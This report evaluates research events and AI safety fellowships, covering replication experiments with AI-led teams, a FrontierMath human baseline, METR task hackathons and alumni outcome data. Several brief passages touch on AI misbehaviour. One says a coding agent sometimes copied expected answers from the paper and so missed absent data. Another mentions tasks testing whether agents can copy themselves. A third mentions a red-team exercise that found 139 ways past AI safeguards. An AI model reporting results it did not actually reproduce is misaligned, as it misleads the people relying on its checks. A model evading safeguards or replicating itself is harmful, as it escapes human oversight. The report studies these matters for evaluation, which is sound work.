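The papers came from 12 leading journals that require researchers to share data and code, and most of these journals employ an editor to check the files. The 85% figure is therefore probably too high for social science as a whole. The error rate is probably too low even for these journals, because only about 30% of the papers came with raw data and the code that cleaned it, and mistakes in the missing files could not be found.

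Journal editors could use the overall rates to decide whether to require data and code, or whether to pay for someone to check them. A report on a single paper can lead to a correction or a retraction. The Institute for Replication (2025) announced that the editors of the *European Economic Review* had retracted a paper on parent–teacher meetings some time after the institute reproduced it. The announcement does not mention whether the check came from a Replication Games event or led to the retraction.

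The event is a small part of the work, much of which depends on people continuing after they go home. Teams spent an average of 13 active days on each paper, although the time varied greatly and the average includes researchers who worked outside the Games.

A participant's account, *Replication Games*, describes how this can go wrong. The writer withdrew from one event because the team planned to use unfamiliar software and could not settle on a paper. At a second event, one teammate came unprepared and another did not come. Halfway through the day, the team learned that the organisers had given the same paper to a group nearby. Both groups had made the same changes to the analysis, so much of the work was redundant. The writer blamed weak incentives, since teammates are strangers who may never meet again and who share any credit. An organiser confirmed much of this and was trying out a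 progress meeting a week after each event. Two events are a small sample, as the writer accepted, but leaving so much unpaid work until after the event is a weakness of the format.

### Teams with and without AI

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) describe a randomised experiment that the institute's organisers ran at seven Games events between February and November 2024. They divided 288 researchers into 103 teams. Human-only teams could not use AI, AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked, and AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and could not read the paper, data or code themselves. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few results, look for coding errors and propose two further checks.

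| Outcome | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major coding errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor coding errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that proposed two good checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Few short events have a design this strong. The organisers randomly assigned teams to the three conditions, registered their analysis plan after a pilot event, and included papers they had already found errors in. The gap in reproduction rates between AI-led teams and the others is much too large to be due to chance.

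The comparison between human-only and AI-assisted teams is less certain. The data are compatible with AI help lowering the reproduction rate by 14 percentage points or raising it by 11. The difference in error detection is clearer, with human-only teams finding about one more major error each. But no group was good at finding errors, and teams missed about 85% of the known ones on average. A single team finding nothing wrong in seven hours is therefore only weak evidence that a paper is sound.

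A journal could have used the experiment to decide whether AI should do the first check of a submitted paper. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average cost, across ten leading economics journals, of about $365 to reproduce one study, so an automatic check that worked even 37% of the time could be worth having. They suggest using AI where human review would cost too much.

Brodeur and colleagues released their results as a working paper in January 2025, two months after the last event, but the journal version did not appear until June 2026. By then the models they had tested, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, were far out of date. That same month, *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) reported a test of newer systems on 221 tasks from 54 papers. Anthropic's Claude Code completed 93.4% of the tasks without human help and got every task right for 78%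 of the papers. OpenAI's Codex completed 62.1%.

These figures are not directly comparable with the 37%, because nearly all of the newer tasks used results that people had already reproduced three times with identical numbers, and the AI-led teams in 2024 had to use a general chatbot instead of a tool built for running code. Even so, an editor who relied on the 37% in the summer of 2026 would have badly underestimated what AI could do.

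The newer test doesn't show whether agents can find major errors, the task on which human-only teams had their clearest lead over AI-assisted ones. Alizadeh and colleagues measured whether an agent could reproduce the published number, which is possible even when a paper contains a serious mistake. Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code were missing. Claude Code identified this every time when it had only the replication files, but just 63% of the time when it also had the original paper, apparently because it tended to take the expected answer from the text.

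A second randomised round with current models, focused on error detection, would be more useful to a journal now than the original experiment, but no such round appears to be public. The format has spread to other questions. At *Man vs. Machine*, a one-day software hackathon with METR among its sponsors, AI use was randomly allowed or forbidden, and METR planned to analyse the submissions and scores.

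### A human score for FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, created FrontierMath to test AI models. Its 300 mathematics questions range from advanced undergraduate level to problems that challenge Fields Medal winners. A model's score is hard to interpret without knowing how well people do, so Epoch AI held a contest at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in March 2025.

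Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports how eight teams, made up of about 40 strong undergraduates and subject experts, did on 23 questions. They had 4.5 hours and could use the internet but not generative AI. Teams solved between 13% and 26% of the questions, with an average of 19%. OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, then the leading model on the benchmark, solved 22%.

The average understates what people can do, because none of the eight teams had experts in all four advanced subjects. Epoch AI therefore also counted a question as solved if any team had solved it, which gave 35%. This figure is too high, because people got eight attempts and the model got one. Epoch AI concluded that human performance on the contest was between the two figures, at about 20 to 30%.

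Epoch AI then had to convert a score on 23 questions into a score on the whole FrontierMath benchmark. The hardest questions made up 70% of the contest but only 40% of the benchmark. Reweighting the results to match the benchmark's mix of difficulty raised the team average to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. Epoch AI gave the human baseline as 30 to 50%.

Epoch AI acknowledged that this last step was weak. The same reweighting gave an estimate of about 37% for o4-mini-medium on the full benchmark, but the model actually scored 19%. The estimate may have been too high because the contest's easier questions were unusually easy for their level. If the reweighting inflated the human scores by the same factor, the human baseline would be about 15 to 27% instead.

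The sample of questions was also too small to rank people against the model. Each question was worth a little over four percentage points, so the model's lead over the average team was less than one question. The model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while participants who answered a survey spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite problem. With a longer contest, people might have moved well ahead.

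Epoch AI expected models to pass the human baseline clearly by the end of 2025. By September 2026, models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, according to the writer Benjamin Todd in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). That score is well above the human baseline whether the right figure is 15% or 50%. The imprecision mattered only while models scored within that range, which is also when someone might have wanted to know whether they had overtaken people.

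Epoch AI promised in its announcement of the contest, *FrontierMath competition*, that the results would "directly inform our understanding of AI capabilities", but it is not clear that anyone was waiting on them to make a decision. A more precise baseline would have needed more teams and more questions, which is hard to justify if no decision depended on it.

### Test tasks for METR

Apart Research ran a hackathon called Code Red in 2024, with METR as the intended user of the work. Apart Research's *Join the AI Evaluation Tasks Bounty Hackathon* invited people to earn money by writing tasks that test whether AI agents could copy themselves or carry out research and development. METR had published a standard format for such tasks, which AISI also used. Participants therefore knew who wanted their work and in what form.

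Apart Research later cited the creation of "hundreds of Tasks for METR" as an example of what a commissioned programme can do. There is no public breakdown of how many of these were ideas, detailed specifications or working tasks. The difference matters because an idea may be a paragraph long, while a working task needs instructions, files, a way of scoring the agent, and tests to check that everything works.

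METR asked for all three kinds of contribution in a separate open call, *Bounty*, which also explains what METR considered a good task. It should take a human professional more than two hours, and ideally some tasks would take more than 20. METR also had to trust that an agent's success or failure reflected its ability and not a bug or a loophole. These conditions are hard to meet in a weekend, when a team may not have 20 working hours in total.

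Rewarding long tasks also gives contributors a reason to overstate how long their tasks take. One contributor to METR's task collection has described this incentive, though this person may have come through the bounty rather than Code Red. If the stated times are too long, an agent that completes the tasks will look more capable than it is. METR can correct for this by timing people on the tasks, but then it has to pay for the measurement it hoped to get from the contributor.

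The number of the hackathon's tasks that METR went on to use is not public either. The clearer benefit to METR is that it gained a staff member. Apart Research says Sami Jawhar joined METR's technical team largely because of a hackathon project, though it does not say the project was for Code Red.

METR's task format did not last well. *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, which describes a test of AI hacking ability, says the format was at an early stage when the test's developers tried it and later seemed "practically discontinued". The paper praises Inspect, a framework that the British government had released in the meantime. Old tasks can be converted to a new format, and the ideas behind them may be as good as ever. But each conversion takes work, which is hardest to justify for tasks that nobody had tested properly.

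### An unpublished report on attacking AI systems

In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. This practice, called red-teaming, is meant to expose weaknesses before somebody exploits them. The exercise was part of NIST's ARIA testing programme, and the AI safety company Humane Intelligence helped run it. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that the teams found 139 new ways past the systems' safeguards.

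That number is hard to use by itself because it does not show how often each method worked, how much harm it could do, or whether one system was safer than another. A company that received the details could fix the individual weaknesses, but a regulator could not tell from the total whether the systems were acceptable.

The exercise also tested NIST's own framework of AI risks, which companies can use to plan their tests. *Wired* reported in August 2025 that participants had found some of the framework's risk categories too poorly defined to be useful in practice. This was probably the more valuable result, because NIST could change the definitions it had written. Two days with 40 users is a reasonable way to find out which definitions cause confusion, since a definition is shown to be unclear if even a few competent people read it differently.

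NIST never published the report. *unofficial publication* (2025), a blog post by one participant, confirms this, notes that it was January 2025, the month the presidency changed hands, and leaves readers to draw their own conclusions. The Decoder also describes the reasons as reportedly political and adds that new federal guidelines call for the same kind of testing. Neither account proves why NIST held the report back. If the political explanation is right, the decision was unrelated to the quality of the exercise, and running the two days in Arlington differently would not have got the report published.

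NIST's staff may still have read the report and used it, but companies that use the framework had to rely on press coverage.

### Sample sizes, skills and the cost of checking

Because every team works on the same question, organisers can combine the answers, which they can't do when 200 teams choose 200 topics. But an event produces less evidence than its number of participants suggests. Participants work in teams, so Epoch AI's 40 mathematicians produced eight scores and the 288 researchers in the AI experiment produced 103. Those 103 teams also worked on only twelve papers, and other papers might have been easier or harder for ChatGPT.

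The participants' skill also affects the answer. In the *Nature* study, teams with more coding experience found fewer of the published results to be robust, probably because experienced people are better at noticing problems. In that case, the 72% would have been lower if every team had been as skilled as the experienced ones. Epoch AI recruited people with exceptional mathematical ability, which made sense for a benchmark aimed at the limits of expertise. But it drew mostly on the Boston area, where few mathematicians specialise in analysis, so it measured the ability of local experts.

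Recruiting only experts would give more reliable results, but the Replication Games are also meant to train junior scholars. In Springer Nature Communities' *A New Hope*, the organisers describe the Games as a chance for these scholars to learn from leading researchers. The institute had held 80 Games with more than 3,500 researchers by late 2025.

Checking the answers can take longer than the event. The Institute for Replication sends each report to the original researchers before releasing it. About 95% of those it contacted replied, and around two-thirds of the checkers thought the exchange had improved their report, for instance by clarifying what a variable meant. The two sides still disagreed over 23% of the papers. This process makes the reports more trustworthy, but it can't be done in a single day.

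Epoch AI had a much easier job because a computer can check the answers to its questions. Its main quality problem was that one participant turned out to have written one of the questions, so it removed that question. METR's long tasks are much harder to check, because somebody has to attempt a task to find out whether it really takes 20 hours. One attempt at each of a hundred such tasks would take 2,000 hours, about as much time as all 288 researchers together spent at the events in the AI experiment.

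## What alumni surveys and career records show

METR's clearest gain from Apart Research's hackathons was a new employee. Many fellowships also rely heavily on their alumni's careers when they argue for funding. Most alumni whom researchers have surveyed or traced went on to work in AI safety, but it is much less clear how many would have done so anyway. The most careful public estimate, for AI Safety Camp, is that perhaps 5 to 10% of participants became researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field.

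### New researchers from AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp's organisers commissioned the research consultancy Arb Research (2024) to assess the programme's impact. Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin, who wrote the assessment, treated new researchers as the camp's main product. They reasoned that a field's output depends on how many researchers it has, how hard they work, how productive they are and how well their projects suit them. They thought a short programme was unlikely to change the last three for long but could bring people into the field.

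Holton and Yagudin tracked 101 people who had attended the fourth, fifth or sixth camp, all of which were held online. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI before the camp and at least one thing afterwards, not counting the camp project and any follow-on work. Excluding those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left eight people (7.9%) who had plausibly changed career.

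A survey of participants from every camp got 24 replies, from about 10% of all participants. Four respondents (17%) said the camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Eight more said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. People with strong feelings about a programme are more likely to answer a survey about it, so the 17% may not represent all participants. If the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, the overall rate would be 1.6%.

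Arb Research estimated a conversion rate of 5 to 10% and gave a 70% chance that a future camp would fall in that range. Sampling error alone makes the estimate imprecise, since eight conversions among 101 people are compatible with a true rate of 4 to 15%.

The method could also overstate or understate the camp's effect. A student who first publishes two years after the camp may simply have reached the stage of a degree when students publish. But the eight would not include someone who moved into AI safety from another kind of AI research, or who took a safety job and published nothing. Holton had expected virtually everyone to be heading for the field already, and was surprised to find several clear examples of changed careers.

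### What a new researcher costs

The organisers had proposed spending $60,000 to $300,000 a year on about 100 participants. Those budgets imply a wide range of costs per new researcher.

| Conversion rate | Source of the rate | Cost per new researcher at $60,000 | Cost per new researcher at $300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | Survey, assuming no conversions among people who did not reply | $37,500 | $187,500 |
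| 5% | Arb Research's low estimate | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 10% | Arb Research's high estimate | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 20.8% | Everyone with a first AI publication after the camp | $2,900 | $14,400 |

Arb Research's main range is $12,000 to $30,000. The lower figure combines the small budget with the low conversion rate, and the higher figure combines the large budget with the high rate. That pairing makes sense if extra money improves the camp's results. If it doesn't, $6,000 to $60,000 is more realistic.

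Arb Research compared these costs with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports AI safety researchers. The fund paid people who were retraining about $53,000 a year. Even if every such grant had produced a researcher who would not otherwise have entered the field, the camp would have cost about the same or less per new researcher.

But the camp's budget leaves out its participants' time. At 130 hours each, 100 people contribute about six and a half years of full-time work. At $53,000 a year, that time is worth about $340,000, more than the largest proposed budget. Counting it would add $34,000 to $69,000 to the cost of each new researcher, though participants also produce research in those hours and may enjoy them, which offsets some of the cost.

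Holton guessed that creating new researchers was worth slightly more than funding established ones, partly because universities, companies or governments might pay the newcomers later. If the charitable fund that supports established researchers also has to pay the newcomers, the two groups compete for money, and a field short of money gains little from adding researchers.

Arb Research declined to judge the quality of anyone's research, arguing that the value of safety work is very hard to assess and that it is often unclear how much a paper makes AI safer or more capable. It also assumed that more AI safety research is good and that the camp did no harm. The estimate therefore gives equal weight to someone who published one minor paper and someone who later led a team.

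Those differences may be large. One of the eight plausible career-changers was Fabien Roger, then at Redwood Research, whom Arb Research considered representative of the group. Anthropic listed Roger as a potential mentor in its call for fellows starting in 2026. If a cheap part-time programme helped to produce even one mentor for later fellows, its cost per researcher understates what it achieved, because that figure counts researchers without measuring their effect on others.

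### How many alumni work in AI safety

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. It received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 78% were working on alignment or control (49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers).

The response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom 85 did not reply. The share of all alumni working in the field could therefore range from 36%, if none of those 85 were, to 90%, if all of them were. It is probably well inside that range, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it.

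People doing independent research are also in very different situations. MATS followed up the fellows in its spring 2024 extension. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, but only 6% were at technical safety organisations, while 33% were doing independent research. Another 17% had not found employment. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, and MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. Five months is a short time to find a job, but "working on AI safety" clearly doesn't always mean that an employer wanted to hire the person.

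MATS reported that 80% of those who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. Organisers of other surveys or programmes may define that work differently. Chris Clay also arrived at roughly 80% in *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, a study of nine fellowships. Clay used AI tools to extract the data and personal judgement to decide who worked in the field, and describes the figure as directional. LASR Labs gives 90% in its recruitment posts, according to *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), a review of 17 programmes by the evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters.

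| Group | Share in AI safety | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp, 24 survey replies | 71% | Work in the field or a side project |
| MATS, 72 survey replies | 78% | A job, an internship or independent research |
| MATS, spring 2024 extension | 61% | Full-time work, including independent research |
| MATS, alumni from before 2025 | 80% | Work on AI safety or security |
| Nine fellowships in Clay's data | About 80% | Clay's judgement of each person's profile |
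| LASR Labs | 90% | Having gone on to work in AI safety or security |

All of these figures show that many alumni stay in the field. The methods behind them differ too much to support a ranking of the programmes, and a programme can raise its figure by admitting people who were already committed to the field.

Some alumni move into work that may increase the risks. In the 2024 survey, 1.4% of respondents said they worked on AI capabilities, which means making models more powerful. MATS first reported 7%, but corrected the figure because it included two people who had not completed the programme in the period covered. Including two more people who were eligible but replied late would have raised the corrected figure to about 4%. Two of the three alumni in this group worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its abilities. The numbers are small, but these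 alumni would have counted as successes if success were measured by the number of people "working in AI".

The next MATS survey, in late 2025, received 123 replies. MATS had trained more than 450 people by about then, so at most around 27% of them answered. Its cohort tables, which cover 106 respondents, list about 95% of them at AI safety organisations and 81% at leading AI companies, so at least three-quarters must be counted in both groups. In its commentary on the same data, MATS gives a much lower range for AI safety organisations, from 50% to somewhat over 80%. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply and suggests reading the survey as an upper bound, but the employment figures are too inconsistent to use even in that way.

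### How many publish, and how soon

The 2024 survey contains a second 78% figure that is easy to confuse with the first. MATS reports that for 78% of respondents, their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Only 68% of respondents had published any alignment research, so the 78% must be a share of a smaller group, presumably those with a publication. If so, it represents about 53% of all respondents.

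The combined figure is also hard to interpret, because "possibly" may mean a one-in-five chance and "probably" a four-in-five chance. If "possibly" means a 30% chance and "probably" a 70% chance, then between 23% and 55% of the publications depended on MATS, with the exact share determined by how many people chose each word. Even that range assumes that alumni guessed correctly what they would have done without MATS.

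The most common type of publication was a LessWrong post, which 45% of alumni had written. Readers who see "published research" may imagine peer review, though a good forum post can be more useful than a weak conference paper. MATS counted papers, forum posts and code as publications, and found that 75% of fellows in the spring 2024 extension group had published something. Conferences had accepted 57% of those results.

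The publication rate among Anthropic's fellows appears to have fallen. Anthropic told applicants for the 2026 cohorts that over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers and over 40% had received a full-time offer. The programme has now had more than 200 fellows, and the current figures are over 65% published and over 35% hired. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* attributes the 80% to the first cohort, which Anthropic had planned for 10 to 15 people. In a group that small, one or two papers change the rate by about ten percentage points.

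The old and new figures also measure different things. A fellow can produce a paper without publishing it, or get a job offer without accepting it. So the figure could drop from 40% to 35% even if Anthropic made offers to the same share of fellows as before.

Recent fellows have also had less time to publish. In the late-2025 MATS survey, 77% of respondents from the fourth to seventh rounds had published something since the programme, compared with 36% of those from the eighth. If half of Anthropic's fellows were recent and only 50% of them had published so far, while 80% of the older half had, the overall rate would be 65%. The fall therefore doesn't show that the larger programme is worse. Anthropic could settle the question by reporting each cohort's publication rate one year after it finished.

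Anthropic originally aimed for every fellow in the first cohort to finish as first or joint first author of a paper, a higher target than any of these figures. Missing it is not a serious failure, since a fellow who drops a bad idea in the fourth month may have learned more than one who publishes it.

### What alumni think the programmes did for them

In the late-2025 survey, MATS asked alumni how the programme had affected their outcomes. They most often named greater research or technical skill (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24), a reference from their mentor (21) and individual support from MATS staff (13).

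MATS writes that connections and credentials dominate and that alumni named skill less often, but its own table contradicts this. The table is the better guide, and the 2024 survey supports it, with 49% of alumni saying MATS had increased their skills and 38% saying it had given them credentials that employers could recognise. MATS's claim would be right if CVs, connections and references were combined, since together they have 75 mentions. But alumni could name several reasons, so those mentions may come from fewer than 75 people.

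Skills and credentials help the field in different ways. A fellow who learns to run better experiments can do work that would otherwise be worse or not exist, while a reference from a well-known mentor may just help a fellow beat another candidate to a job. Thomas-Walters argues in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* that a placement makes the field larger or better only if the person would not have got there without the programme and the employer would not have found somebody equally good.

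Alumni can make an informed guess about whether a program got them a job, but they cannot know whether the employer made a better hire as a result, because they rarely know who else applied. A former fellow may be right that MATS was the reason for getting a job, even if the employer would have been just as happy with the next candidate.

Credentials still have value if they make hiring easier. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders in late 2025 and found that they relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's recommendation. A fellowship gives a mentor three months to form an opinion. Some employers thought even that was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials to assess more people, though less research would get done. An employer that avoids one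 bad hire benefits from the fellowship even if all the fellows would have entered the field anyway.

Another result from the 2024 survey bears on the first condition. MATS found that 30% of alumni would have taken part without any stipend, when the programme paid $4,800 a month. Thomas-Walters considers this possibly the most significant finding in the survey, because people willing to do research unpaid are the most likely to have found another way in. MATS may therefore be taking credit for results that come from its selection of participants. That is a fair warning, but people willing to work unpaid may still be unable to find a mentor. The result also implies that about 70% would not have taken part without some pay, or were unsure.

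Accounts of how new organisations began are more specific. Marius Hobbhahn said that Apollo Research, a safety organisation, "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". The founders of Timaeus, another research group, were more cautious. They said that something like their research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but that MATS had probably brought it forward by more than a year. Founders know much about how their organisations began, so their accounts deserve more weight than a ticked box. MATS's general question about influence could produce seemingly inconsistent answers. One person who had organised two conferences said that probably neither would have happened otherwise, that MATS had sped them up by less than six months, and that it had sped them up by more than six months.

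A few alumni described harm. One said the programme had slowed their interest and involvement in AI safety and left them feeling they had no place in the community. Another said they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their job. MATS deserves credit for asking about harm and publishing the answers. But people with bad experiences may be the least likely to reply, and none of these studies compares alumni with similar people who did not attend.

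### People who attend several programmes

Clay wrote *Where do AI safety fellows go?* mainly to trace how people move between programmes. Of the 647 people profiled from nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal and IAPS, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one after, so 13 had done both.

Among ERA's alumni, 20.2% went on to another fellowship, compared with 6.9% at MATS, whose fellows were more likely to have done one beforehand (15.1%). ERA therefore seems to be partly a step towards other programmes, although it is about as competitive as most of them. Clay thought it inefficient for more than a tenth of alumni to do another fellowship. A reader compared it to a student doing several internships before graduating, which seems reasonable if the second fellowship teaches something new.

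The true share is probably higher than 21.5%. Clay used LinkedIn profiles, which cover an estimated third to half of alumni, and people often leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles. The dataset also includes current fellows, who have not yet had a chance to do another fellowship. The missing alumni could also bias the estimate of how many stay in the field. Clay found 218 MATS alumni, fewer than half of the 446 MATS had reported. A reader suggested that people who had left AI safety were probably less likely to mention the fellowship.

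Two programmes can claim credit for the same organisation, just as they can for the same paper. Hobbhahn credited MATS with the existence of Apollo Research, while AI Safety Camp participants who answered Arb Research's survey listed Apollo among the projects they had joined or started with people from the camp. A funder who added up the two programmes' successes would count Apollo twice, and adding up their conversion rates would cause double counting on a larger scale.

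### Which people the field needs

Whether an employer would have found someone equally good depends on which people are scarce. Kairos and Constellation argue that generalists are the scarcest, meaning people who can run programmes, manage staff, raise money or found organisations. They report that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research vacancy may attract hundreds of applicants but only zero to five who meet the core requirements. They counted about seven fellowships for non-researchers, with around 300 places in 2026, compared with 2,000 to 2,500 places for researchers.

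If that is right, many fellows who get junior research posts are taking jobs that other qualified people would have filled. But the evidence is thin, as it comes from the two organisations' own work, their hiring experience and about 30 conversations with senior leaders. The organisations claim only that generalists are harder to find than researchers, and decline to say which group does more good.

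In *AI safety fieldbuilding*, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours recommends recruiting, training and connecting others as one of the most important paths for reducing catastrophic risk from AI, even for people well suited to research.

The MATS interviews suggest that research has a shortage too, but of senior people. An experienced researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so employers hire people who need little supervision and turn away promising beginners. Interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years as AI takes over more of it. This makes it harder to justify a programme by how many new juniors it produces, and strengthens the case for the few programmes that help people become mentors, though becoming one can take years.

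Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, defends the training on two other grounds, the first of which is speed. In a reply to Thomas-Walters, he wrote that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and does not expect all of them to owe their careers to it. He added that the best applicants would presumably take a full-time safety job if they could get one immediately, since MATS pays less and has less prestige.

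Speeding up a research career is worth more, relative to creating one, if human research will matter for only a few more years. In the simple cost model, a newcomer who needs a year to become productive adds one researcher-year if human research matters for two more years, and nine if it matters for ten. Getting someone started six months earlier adds half a researcher-year in either case, which is half the value of a new career on the short timeline and about a twentieth on the long one. Direct evidence of speed-ups is limited, though. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. MATS did not report how much sooner alumni entered the field.

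Kidd also argues that alumni start organisations, which then employ other people. MATS reports that 10% of alumni who graduated before 2025 co-founded AI safety or security start-ups that are still active. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd estimates that applications to MATS from fellows are growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of researchers in the field is growing only 1.25-fold. At 1.25-fold a year, the field would be about six times larger in eight years, short of the ten- to hundredfold growth Kidd has in mind. New organisations could employ some of the people whom existing ones lack the capacity to supervise.

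Kidd acknowledges a conflict of interest as a founder, and Kidd's profile also lists roles as an adviser to Pivotal and a board member of a London centre for AI safety researchers. But Kidd's argument partly supports Kairos and Constellation, since founders are among the people they consider scarce. They still disagree with Kidd about whether research fellowships are a good way to find such people. Kairos and Constellation say that research fellows rarely move into other kinds of work. However, 10% of MATS alumni became founders, which is evidence against this, at least for one very selective programme, although many of their organisations do research.

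A critic who replied to Kidd disputed the quality of the people as well as the number. They thought the typical MATS participant had become worse over several cohorts, and that by the end of the programme half of participants could not explain why AI might threaten human existence. Kidd disagreed, saying that MATS had become more selective, admitting 4.3% of applicants in summer 2025 compared with 33% in summer 2022, and that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had all improved. The critic replied that most of this evidence measured machine learning skill, which companies building dangerous systems also want.

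Kidd largely accepted that more mentors now look for people who can carry out experiments, and saw this as an advantage. Kidd and the critic disagree about what makes a good safety researcher, so a higher placement rate would not change the critic's mind. If the critic is right, a programme could improve on every published measure while producing people who contribute less to safety.

Scarcity is easier to test. Thomas-Walters suggests collecting data on how long vacancies stay open, how often employers readvertise them and how many people apply for each post, and asking managers why a search failed. An even simpler method is to ask each organisation that hires a former fellow what it would have done if that person had not applied. The fellowship has added a researcher if the post would have stayed empty, but it has done little to relieve a shortage if most managers would have hired someone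 nearly as good within a week.

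## The missing comparison group and what selection records add

An employer can report what would have happened to a job if a former fellow had not applied for it. Learning what would have happened to the fellow without the fellowship requires comparing fellows with similar people who did not attend. AI safety programmes have the data for this comparison, but there is little sign that any has published one.

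### An audit of 17 programmes

For *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Laura Thomas-Walters checked what 17 programmes had published about their own effects. The programmes included MATS, LASR Labs, ERA, AI Safety Camp, Apart Research and Anthropic's fellowship. None had published a comparison group of any kind, and those that discussed what would have happened without the programme relied on participants' guesses. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, two put caveats next to their main figure, and one gave a full cost per outcome. None had fixed its measures of success before a cohort began.

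Thomas-Walters counted at least $70 million in funding for such programmes and found that the better-funded ones tended to publish less. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has raised $35 million and says that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months". It does not define such a role or say how many graduates the figure covers. AI Safety Camp, with a much smaller budget, was the only programme that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full.

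Ryan Kidd of MATS suggested that AI Safety Camp had commissioned its assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programmes had less reason to do so. Kidd added that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never published the results. Funders may know more than the audit could find, but other donors and applicants can't use unpublished results, and outsiders can't tell whether Coefficient Giving used a comparison group.

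The audit soon prompted ML4Good, another training programme, to publish an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. ML4Good also said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

### How a near-miss study would work

Thomas-Walters points out that all 17 programmes reject most of their applicants, score them numerically and keep their contact details. She proposes using these records for a near-miss comparison, which economists call a regression discontinuity design. If a programme has 30 places, the applicants ranked 30th and 31st are probably about equally good, but only the 30th gets in. If people just above the cutoff later do much better than people just below it, the programme is the most likely reason.

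The study would have four steps:

1. Define success before looking at the data. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision as the main measure, and publication as a secondary one.
2. Take the scores from past application rounds and mark the admission line in each.
3. Look up what people on both sides of the line did next. LinkedIn and conference proceedings show much of this, so the study does not depend on anyone answering a survey.
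4. Compare the two groups. The full version estimates how outcomes rise with application scores on each side, then measures any extra jump at the line.

Programmes collected the scores to choose participants, so Thomas-Walters says they would need fresh consent from past applicants or a documented legal basis for using the scores in research. She also recommends adding a consent box to future application forms.

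The comparison works only if the order of applicants near the cutoff is mostly luck, and there is some evidence that it is. LawrenceC's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* reports a senior researcher's retrospective ratings of 60 junior researchers on a ten-point scale. The average rating hardly changed between the first and later judgements, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points. The two strongest performers were first rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". LawrenceC had applied for OpenAI internships twice without getting an interview, and later worked at Redwood Research.

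Small cohorts are the main statistical problem. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time, and ARENA, which trains research engineers, takes 30. If 60% of applicants just below the cutoff and 80% of those just above it work in AI safety after 18 months, a study would need about 80 people on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take at least eight cohorts if each supplied ten people on each side. Detecting a smaller difference, between 70% and 80%, would take about 290 people on each side, or 29 cohorts. The full version needs even more people because it also has to estimate how outcomes vary with the scores.

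Thomas-Walters therefore wants programmes to pool their records, although a pooled study would give an average effect and could not show which programmes worked best. A study that is too small would probably find no clear difference, and readers might wrongly conclude that the programmes do not work.

The admission cutoff at MATS is also harder to locate than the proposal assumes. An unsigned analysis of MATS selection records, dated 10 May 2026, describes how MATS chose its summer 2026 cohort. Language models screened and scored the applications, and roughly the top 600 applicants went on to apply to individual streams. Each stream ranked its own applicants. MATS then made its offers and put about 63 more people on a waiting list.

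The cut at 600 is sharp, but streams almost never ranked applicants from the bottom tenth of those who passed it, so getting just over the line hardly changed anyone's chance of becoming a fellow. A useful comparison would have to be within each stream, between the last person to get an offer and the first person on the waiting list. With about 120 places spread over 100 mentors, many streams would supply only one or two such pairs.

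Some applicants who narrowly miss a place at MATS reapply and get in, and others join a different fellowship. Leaving them out would remove some of the most persistent people from the comparison group. The usual solution is to classify everyone by the first admissions decision they received, whatever they did later. The study then measures the effect of getting one offer, which is smaller than the effect of attending a fellowship compared with attending none.

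### Time, mentors and the best fellows

Kidd objected most strongly to a commenter's more demanding proposal that MATS choose at random among its best applicants for one round and follow both groups for several years. He replied that AI may match human abilities within a few years, so every cohort matters, and that MATS's most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. Mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and Kidd regards them as MATS's main client. A lottery could drive mentors away, and MATS would find them the hardest people to replace.

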